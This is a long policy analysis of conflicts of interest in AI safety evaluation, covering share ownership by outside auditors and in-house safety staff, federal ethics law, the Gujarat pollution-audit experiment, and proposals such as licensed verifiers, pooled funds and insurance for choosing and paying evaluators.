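METR had only 35 staff in August 2026, although it offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) ("Unable to hire at $500,000 a year: AI safety faces a talent shortage"), which relays a Business Insider interview with Barnes. She said METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people.

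The salary is less than 40 percent of what Anthropic spends on its average employee in a year. In an earlier job advertisement, METR described its pay as competitive with San Francisco-area technology jobs, "excluding equity".

Demand for outside evaluators is likely to grow. Irwin reports that a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, on top of a yearly audit. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions these evaluations raise. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois act's independence and competence requirements to reduce the choice of auditors considerably, at least in the short term. Accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

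Barnes and Frazier describe a shortage of skill, but nobody seems to have counted how many qualified evaluators own shares in frontier developers, so it is unclear how many people an ownership ban would exclude. That number also depends on how broad the ban is. Suppose there were 300 qualified people, of whom 100 owned only Anthropic shares, 100 owned only OpenAI shares and 100 owned no shares in any frontier developer. A ban on owning the client's shares would leave 200 people available to audit either company, while a ban on owning shares in any frontier developer would leave 100.

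The SEC heard in 2000 that its ban on owning shares made it hard to recruit auditors, but the ban then stopped partners at the largest firms from investing in thousands of companies. An AI evaluator would have to avoid investing in perhaps half a dozen. For most candidates, the gap in pay between METR and Anthropic is probably a much bigger obstacle than having to sell shares they already own.

The shortage therefore justifies giving evaluators time to sell and exempting small indirect holdings, but it is a weak reason to let someone with $10 million in a company's shares judge whether its model is dangerous. If the only available expert who can run an important test owns shares, the evaluator could let her run it and have an expert without shares check the results. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to justify any such exception and disclose it prominently.

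### Officials who test AI models

US government evaluators already face a stricter law than the one in Illinois. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch employees from working on a matter that they know would directly and predictably affect their own finances. This includes staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. An employee who breaks the law can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the violation is wilful.

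Under the law, an official's financial interests also include those of her spouse and minor children, and those of any company with which she is negotiating a job. An official who is discussing a position at OpenAI must therefore stop working on OpenAI's models. The analyst pay rules had no such protection, and analysts who covered banks tended to favour those that might hire them.

Section 208 allows officials to own shares. If the shares create a conflict, officials can sell them, stay out of the matter or, in some cases, get a waiver from their agency. Federal ethics rules exempt diversified funds and have long exempted small holdings in listed companies, up to a total of $15,000 when the matter involves a particular company. An official could have owned about 150 Anthropic shares, at the closing price on the first day of trading, and still tested the company's models. The small-holdings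 exemption does not cover private companies, so a single OpenAI share could disqualify an official from testing OpenAI's models.

This law applies only to interests the official knows about, so the PwC partner whose wife secretly had a $250 stake in his client would not have broken it. An official might also argue that a voluntary test does not affect a company's value directly enough to count, especially if the government cannot block the model's release. Agencies can avoid this argument by telling their testers to sell their holdings.

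If a federal official has to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest, the government can also let her defer the capital gains tax, provided that she puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. Evaluators at METR or Apollo cannot defer the tax this way. Congress could extend the deferral to employees of the licensed organisations in the FRONTIER Act, which would remove one of their stronger reasons for keeping the shares.

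A government contract alone does not bring private evaluators under Section 208, and the law does not apply to officials of other countries. British civil servants, including staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, must declare any shares that their official position could help them profit from, and their department can then tell them to sell.

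## Who should choose and pay the outside AI evaluator

An evaluator with no shares in a developer may still want the developer's next contract. The developer can hire a more lenient firm instead, and it can usually refuse to let anyone test its unreleased models. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's results, but an evaluator on a fixed fee can still lose the next contract.

### Audit committees

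The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the hiring of auditors from managers to the audit committee and barred the committee's members from taking consulting fees from the company. The committee also sets the audit firm's fee and settles its disputes with managers. If Ana, the auditor in the Chicago example, insists that the manufacturer's unsold goods have lost value, the finance chief cannot fire her firm for it.

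Critics reply that the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Committee members work part-time and learn much of what they know about the audit from managers. After the Act, auditors told Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright in interviews that committees had become more diligent and powerful, but that managers still often influenced which firm got the job. After Enron, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed that companies insure their shareholders against false accounts and that the insurer choose and pay the auditor.

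An AI developer's board could set up a similar committee to hire evaluators. This would probably help, because the executives who want to release a model would no longer choose who tests it. But directors have less reason to hire a strict evaluator than a strict auditor. Shareholders are among the main readers of a company's accounts, so directors who serve them have a reason to want an honest audit. An AI disaster might mostly hurt people who own no shares in the developer.

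### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, set up a system of environmental audits for highly polluting factories. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, renewed every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

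These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors charged as little as $200, so they were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Of 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

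- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 per plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

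Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for particulates (soot and dust) that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for particulates that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
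| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors seem to have made up numbers just below the limit, which would not stand out to the regulator. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit.

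Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average difference also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate by between a third and almost a half, although the researchers had good reasons to think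 those readings were genuine.

The share of plants within the legal limits barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore mattered most to the dirtiest plants. An AI evaluator's honest report might have much less effect if nobody could stop the developer from releasing the model.

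Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat adopted a version of it statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials can't pick favourites either, and the plants pay a fixed price. 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, lists random assignment, set fees and rechecks among the changes, but not the accuracy bonus.

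### What the experiment leaves unknown

The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment and rechecks separately, so every plant in the new system got all three, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The auditors' fee also nearly doubled, and it came from funds raised for the study rather than from the plants.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, and this feedback may have had its own effect.

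Rechecks alone may also improve reporting. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if a college had recently rechecked one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the rechecks. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. The argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. For AI, the most important open question is whether a developer could safely keep choosing its evaluator if someone else regularly rechecked the evaluator's work.

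The experiment also provides little evidence about unconscious bias, because an auditor who invents a reading knows she is lying. In Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment, agents favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee.

Rechecking an AI evaluation is harder than measuring the smoke from a boiler again. A second team can rerun an automated test on the same version of a model, but two careful experts may disagree about whether the model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. If an evaluator's bonus depended on agreeing with a second expert, she might report the conclusion she expected him to reach instead of her own.

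### When the developer or a donor pays

There are at least six ways to arrange the choice and payment of AI evaluators:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | Evaluator wants more work |
| Donations | Evaluator and developer agree | Donors | Evaluator needs access, and donors have their own views |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Verifier wants more work |
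| Assignment | Regulator or random draw | Developer, at a set price | Evaluator may lack the right skills |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Developers jointly | Industry may influence the fund |
| Insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer ignores losses above its limit |

Apollo Research uses ordinary contracts. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and it refuses fees that depend on the outcome. It presents this as the right approach until the field has developed enough for other arrangements to be promising. A fair price at least pays for proper work, which many plants in Gujarat were not paying for.

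However, Apollo's clients can take their business elsewhere. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator working only for them will find it hard not to depend on one. Even with six clients paying equal fees, it would get almost 17 percent of its income from each, more than the 15 percent at which international rules for auditors require safeguards.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that the prospect of future business can influence an evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

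METR avoids this problem by relying on donations, though a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but Barnes wrote in an earlier post that METR was open to such donations as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

The stricter rule has become more expensive to follow because Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees rich, and some of those who care most about AI safety will want to donate to organisations like METR. If METR accepted their donations, its budget could rise and fall with Anthropic's share price even though Anthropic itself paid nothing.

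AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, set up to promote independent audits. According to Fortune (2026), it has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but an organisation that tests a company's models needs a stricter rule on donations than one that promotes audits.

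Donors can also bias an evaluator towards alarm. A donor who gives to METR because she fears AI may be disappointed by a report that finds little danger. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a large system of assessments.

### The case for licensed verifiers

Many recent proposals would let developers choose a verifier from private organisations that the government has licensed. The government would set the level of safety, and the verifiers would compete to check whether developers meet it.

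AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises these proposals and traces them to two people. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a version called "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Hadfield's co-author on *Regulatory Markets* works at Anthropic, a developer that the system might oversee.

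Supporters say that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Private verifiers could hire specialists, update their tests more quickly, and check whether companies keep their promises. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares current AI law to a law that would make Walmart publish its income without an audit, so the public could not tell whether the number was true.

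Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would be separate. Developers would opt in to gain a trusted certificate and more legal certainty. A voluntary system may miss the developers that most need checking. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year even though the law required one, and the results suggest that especially dirty plants were less likely to file under the old system.

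States have been slow to try the idea. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad finding. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

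### Whether developers would hire their own referees

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Verifiers would then compete to please developers rather than the public. Competition among auditors in Gujarat drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one, and a developer might similarly prefer a verifier that asked fewer questions.

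An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that drug companies do not get the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. In the United States, a government agency makes that decision, not a firm the drug company hired, so the comparison supports outside review more than it supports letting developers choose the reviewer.

A better reply is that the verifier would need its licence more than it needs any single client. Under the bill, it loses the licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. It can keep the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

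Suppose an honest report would cost a verifier a $10 million contract, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million in future work. Leniency is then more profitable unless it carries more than a 10 percent chance of losing the licence. If leniency is exposed only when a dangerous model causes visible harm, and only one in 50 does, that chance is about 2 percent, which is too low to deter it. If officials rechecked one assessment in five and always recognised leniency, the chance would be at least 20 percent, and honesty would be more profitable.

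The bill lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But the department does not have to do so, and the bill does not specify who would choose the verifier for the second assessment. Gujarat's regulator had the power to punish false reports, yet auditors kept filing them. Regular random rechecks would be a much stronger safeguard than a power that officials use only after something has gone wrong.

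Because a verifier doesn't risk its licence over a problem it warned about, it might recommend dozens of corrections to protect itself, and the developer might struggle to tell which ones mattered. Rechecks should therefore look for exaggerated warnings as well as missing ones.

The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The reports could show Congress that the system was failing, but they would not change whom a verifier has to please in the meantime.

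### Assignment by a regulator, or payment from a pooled fund

Congress could keep the licences but have the Commerce Department assign a licensed verifier to each developer. The developer would pay a price set in advance. A verifier could then gain nothing from a reputation for leniency, because developers would not choose their verifiers.

Random assignment is harder with a few developers than with hundreds of factories. A verifier might specialise in cyberattacks and know little about biology, or need months to learn how a developer trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly. The department could draw verifiers for, say, three years from those with the right skills, and let them hire specialists for any skills they lack.

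A regulator free to choose the verifier might assign a strict one to a company the government disliked and a lenient one to a political ally. A public random draw would prevent this if nobody manipulated the list of qualified verifiers.

Koivula and Tlaie would have a fund choose the evaluator instead. Each large developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this would bring in $10 million to $50 million per company, since the top companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year. Even $10 million would pay about 20 people at METR's top advertised salary, before any other costs.

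An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to convene the founding members and provide the initial money. If developers could leave whenever they disliked the results, an assessor would have to worry about offending the whole industry instead of one client. A compulsory levy would solve this problem but would require a law.

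The evidence from Gujarat supports either arrangement, since neither lets the company under review choose its evaluator. Assignment is easier to add to the FRONTIER Act, which already creates the licences. It should come with random rechecks, because nobody knows whether assignment would have worked in Gujarat without them.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would assess a developer's models and set a premium before covering the developer. If the insurer carelessly approved a dangerous model, it would have to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary verifier would keep its fee even if it made the same mistake.

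Insurers can also have a stronger incentive to prevent harm than the companies they cover. An article from LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fire. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant also protects her neighbours, but she gains nothing from protecting them. A company that insures the whole street benefits from every house that does not burn, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might want to fund safety research that helped them all.

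The biggest weakness is that insurers cap their payouts. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected cost is only $10 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to the public and $5 million to the insurer. If it cost $50 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

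Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. A law could give insurers access to developers' models, but insurers would still need skilled evaluators, who are already scarce. They also have no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate a price.

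Insurance therefore works better alongside outside evaluation than in place of it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge developers less if they undergo credible assessments. The insurer could also choose the evaluator, as in Ronen's plan for financial audits. The choice would then at least be made by a party that loses money if the evaluator is wrong.

### Dependence on access

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs access to the developer's models. Barnes has named METR's free use of companies' models as one of METR's conflicting incentives. METR needed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in its risk assessment in early 2026, and a company that disliked the report could decline to take part next time.

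The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a right of access instead. A developer would have to let them see unredacted documents, question staff and examine its systems, or face daily fines. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any important limits on what it saw. An evaluator with these rights would have less reason to stay friendly with the developer, whoever paid its fee.

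Evaluators without a licence would not get these rights. METR could buy access to public models at the normal price if its donors covered the cost, but it would still need the developer's permission to test a model before release.

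## Whether safety staff inside AI companies should hold their employer's shares

An outside evaluator who has to sell her shares in a developer receives the market price and keeps her job. A developer's own safety staff, however, receive a large part of their pay in shares, which continue to vest while they stay at the company. Banning them from holding those shares would therefore also change how the company pays them.

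### Scholl's argument for cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that AI companies were making a basic mistake in how they paid the staff who judge whether a new model is safe to build and release. Like nearly all staff at these companies, they receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. They therefore risk "personally losing huge sums of money" if they raise the alarm. Scholl proposed paying them in cash instead.

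The claim about pay is easy to confirm from job advertisements. The link between a warning and the share price is less certain. If executives ignore an evaluator's warning, the price does not move, so she loses money only if they act on it. A week's delay might cost her little, while a decision to stop training more powerful models could cost her most of her wealth. Scholl's argument is therefore strongest for the most serious warnings.

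Paying evaluators in cash from now on would not affect the shares they already own. An evaluator with $10 million in vested shares would still hold them after her first cash bonus. For long-serving staff, Scholl's proposal would also need a rule about selling existing shares.

Scholl counted company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) as risk evaluators. He thought this group was much smaller than the whole workforce, but he was not sure who had the most influence over risk assessments.

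An evaluator rarely faces a clear choice between money and human survival. She usually has to decide whether an ambiguous test result matters, and even honourable people can talk themselves into the convenient answer. This is a reply to some readers' objection that a person who would put money ahead of human survival should not have the job.

### Why Carlsmith accepted shares

The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was leaving a large charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thinks the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that Anthropic might one day have to stop building it even if its competitors continued, and wished he were more confident that it would. He admitted that shares in Anthropic could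 make him less willing to push for anything that hurt the company commercially.

Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking his employer's shares. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said the shares might distort his beliefs about a risk, or he might see the risk clearly and still put his interests as a shareholder ahead of the world's. He thought refusing the shares would do much to solve both problems.

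But he did not want to turn down so much money lightly. He could donate some of it, and he also wanted the freedom to change careers, fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He openly weighed his own interests as well as other people's. He planned to accept the shares, keep thinking about the conflict, and sell them or give them up if his role or the situation changed.

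The weakness of this plan is that he would have to judge for himself when the conflict had become too serious, and the shares could bias that judgement too. Giving up the shares would also cost him more as their price rose.

An employee can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would make him leave. Another Anthropic employee began a list of such events before joining, added to it as new issues came up, and promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. One item was a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, a critic asked why the rewrite did not count as a violation. A written promise is better than none, but the employee who made it still has to decide which events it covers.

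### Whether a costly warning is more convincing

If a safety researcher with $10 million in her employer's shares tells her colleagues not to release a model, they know the warning could cost her a lot of money and can infer that she probably means it. Economists call this a costly signal. The same warning might be less convincing if the company paid her in cash.

But shares make warnings more credible by discouraging people from giving them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. An evaluator without shares warns readily, while one with shares warns only when she is very sure:

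| | Evaluator without shares | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models she warns about | 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Safe models she warns about | 270 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 25% | 71% |
| Chance that a model she clears is dangerous | 1.6% | 5.9% |

The shareholder's warnings are almost three times as likely to be right, but she misses 55 dangerous models instead of 10. Colleagues can investigate a false alarm, but they have no reason to look further when she misses a danger. If most safety reports clear the model, readers mainly need to trust findings that a model is safe, and holding shares makes those findings less reliable.

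The example also assumes that the evaluator gives many false alarms when she holds no shares. If she is careful without shares, her warnings are just as believable and the shares add nothing. Shares also add little if her colleagues know she does not care about money.

Ideally, a company would decide in advance which test results should stop a release, so nobody would need to ask how much the evaluator stood to lose. But such rules are hard to write for every situation, and a lot depends on whom the executives believe.

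A related objection is that colleagues may listen more to someone who shares their losses. An evaluator with shares can tell them that a delay will hurt her as much as it hurts them. If the company pays her differently, they may see her as part of a rival faction. This seems plausible, but belonging to their group can also bias her. In Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment, agents favoured their own side even when they were paid a flat fee.

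Owning shares probably makes an employee's warnings less credible to people outside the company. Many people think AI companies talk about human extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and an employee with shares will have trouble answering that suspicion. One person heard both objections when he suggested something similar, but still concluded that AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

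### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he was worried about unsafe development and people underestimating what AI can do. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Scoop*, his post drew more than 115 million views.

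Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any shares vest. He left after four, so he got none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His warning was credible both because leaving had cost him money and because he no longer had a stake in Anthropic.

He still had equity in OpenAI. His warning was about the whole industry, so anyone who took it seriously would have worried about OpenAI too, which counts against the suspicion that he wanted to damage a competitor.

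Coxon's case shows that shares do not stop everyone from leaving. It shows little about how many they do stop, because someone who stays quiet until her shares vest does not make the news. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years before leaving, and presumably owned vested shares by then. Some may have waited for the money, but people also need time to learn enough to have something to say.

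Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and he also did not accuse anyone of softening a risk assessment. But he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make the company cut corners.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger wrote this while employed there, ten weeks before the company listed its shares. Whether he holds shares is not public, but if he does, they did not stop him from criticizing the company publicly.

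However, general warnings may not cost shareholders much. Anthropic still sold about $81 billion of shares that November. A finding that a particular model was too dangerous to release would probably cost shareholders more, so public statements about AI in general are weak evidence of how an evaluator would handle such a finding.

### OpenAI's exit terms

A company can also deliberately use shares to keep people quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested.

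Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been there. OpenAI promised to leave vested equity alone and released most former employees from their non-disparagement obligations.

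People who believe in costly signals can cite Kokotajlo, who was taken more seriously once others knew what he had been willing to give up. But if OpenAI had paid him in cash, it would have had no vested equity to threaten him with, and he could have spoken freely from the start. Other former employees, including Barnes of METR, signed the non-disparagement agreement that he refused to sign.

The exit terms are therefore a separate reason to pay safety staff in cash. Scholl worried that an evaluator would want the share price to stay high. OpenAI's control over its private shares would have given staff a reason to keep quiet even if the price never changed. A stock market listing reduces this control, because staff can sell their vested shares or move them to their own broker. They can still lose unvested shares if they resign or are dismissed.

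### Whether companies could afford to pay cash

Scholl proposed changing the pay of evaluators only, and one critic doubted that AI companies had enough cash to do it. He estimated that a mid-level researcher or engineer earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity of 1,000 such people with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. For 100 evaluators, it would cost about $60 million.

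Pay has risen since then, but so has the companies' cash. At Anthropic's average staff cost of about $1.3 million a year, paying 100 evaluators entirely in cash would cost $130 million a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's share prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand, about a thousand times as much. Most of that cash already has a purpose, because Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. But a company that can take on commitments of that size can afford $130 million for evaluators, though a small start-up might not be able to.

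Keeping cash pay attractive is harder. Suppose an engineer receives $1 million in shares and an evaluator receives $1 million in cash. If the share price then rises fivefold, the engineer has $5 million. The evaluator may regret her choice of job, and the next good candidate may choose engineering. The company could promise to make up the difference, but then her pay would depend on the share price again.

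Carlsmith distinguished between paying safety staff the same amount in cash instead of shares and paying them less. He expected lower pay to deter people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, and he thought many strong AI researchers were like this. Investment banks had a similar problem when star analysts left after the 2003 reforms. Carlsmith was unsure whether people should expect safety staff to refuse their shares voluntarily. The most conscientious employees would then take a large pay cut while the others kept their stakes.

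On the other hand, very valuable shares may attract people who care mostly about getting rich. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money before the mission, and that the company has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer. Offering evaluators cash instead of shares would be a better test, because candidates motivated mostly by wealth would look elsewhere.

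### The executives' shares

Evaluators usually advise on a release, and the executives who decide own far more shares. If Anthropic's share price fell by 5 percent, an evaluator with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000, while a founder with $20 billion would lose $1 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the founders. Paying evaluators in cash would not reduce his conflict of interest or that of the other founders.

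Anthropic's trust, which can elect most of the directors, is meant to have no financial stake in the company. However, according to Anthropic's prospectus, a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees, who both have a lot of money in the company, can overrule the trust if they act together.

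An evaluator's independence matters even when an executive makes the decision, because it is harder to release a dangerous model after the evaluator has warned against it. According to an Anthropic employee, the trustees also receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. They cannot test the model themselves, so if everyone who writes those reports owns shares, the trustees have to rely on people with a financial stake.

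Taking away executives' shares might help too, but it would not guarantee caution, because an executive can want to beat competitors for reasons other than money. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The next year, several of its safety researchers resigned, and one of their leaders complained that safety had taken second place to products.

### Salaries, friendships and loyalty

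One Anthropic employee who owns shares told Scholl they accounted for only a tiny part of his bias. He worried more about the influence of his friends and colleagues, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing secrets. He thought even living in Berkeley rather than San Francisco affected people's views about AI at least ten times as much as equity did. He could not remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money.

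The employee's failure to notice an effect is weak evidence that there was none, because agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. He accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt his account. But the same experiment supports his view that loyalty matters.

Whether safety staff have more salary or more share value at risk when they give a warning depends on how long they have worked at the company. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year, a warning would raise her chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and she would need a year to find a similar job. Her expected loss of salary would be $50,000. If the warning also lowered the share price by 5 percent, a new employee with $100,000 in shares would lose another $5,000, but a veteran with $10 million would lose another $500,000. Paying staff in cash instead of shares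 would therefore remove little of the new employee's incentive to stay quiet but most of the veteran's, and the veteran probably has more influence over the final report.

Companies can't do much about friendships between evaluators and the people who trained the model, because the two groups need to talk, and colleagues who talk every day often become friends. But companies can easily stop granting evaluators shares. It makes sense to remove that conflict, as long as nobody then assumes that the evaluators are impartial.

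### Shares that employees have promised to charity

An employee who plans to give her shares to charity, as Barnes pledged to do with her OpenAI shares, may still want the price to rise so that the charity receives more.

Anthropic has increased this incentive by matching some of its employees' donations. According to one employee, relatively early staff can pledge up to half their equity, and the company adds three times as much. For later staff, the company matches up to a quarter of their equity one for one.

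Suppose an early employee with $10 million in shares pledges half to charity, and the company matches the pledge three to one, also in shares. She keeps $5 million, and charities will receive $20 million. Before the pledge, a 5 percent fall in the share price would have cost her $500,000. Now it would cost her $250,000 and the charities $1 million. If she cares about a charity's dollar more than a quarter as much as her own, the pledge gives her a stronger reason to protect the share price. Without the match, it would do so only if she cared more about a charity's dollar than her own.

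Planning to give can also lead employees to take on more risk. The employee who described the match had helped colleagues plan their donations. He believed that many who sold shares in earlier buybacks had used the money to exercise more options, because the tax rules made this a good way to donate more later if the price rose.

An evaluator can have this conflict without owning any shares. Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would come to more than $112 billion at their estimated fortunes. The company has also pledged 5 percent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If an evaluator expects this money to pay for causes she believes in, a fall in the share price would hurt those causes. The employee who thought his shares hardly biased him estimated that other people's pledges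 already gave him 99 percent of his altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

He may be right about himself, but most people care more about losing their own money than about a charity losing someone else's. Paying them in cash would remove the stronger incentive and leave the weaker one.

The donations may also influence people outside the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, argues that Anthropic's employees share friends, information, advisers and a financial interest in the company. It concedes that some of them criticise Anthropic, but predicts that the others will agree enough to affect which safety work gets funded. There is little evidence so far for or against this prediction.

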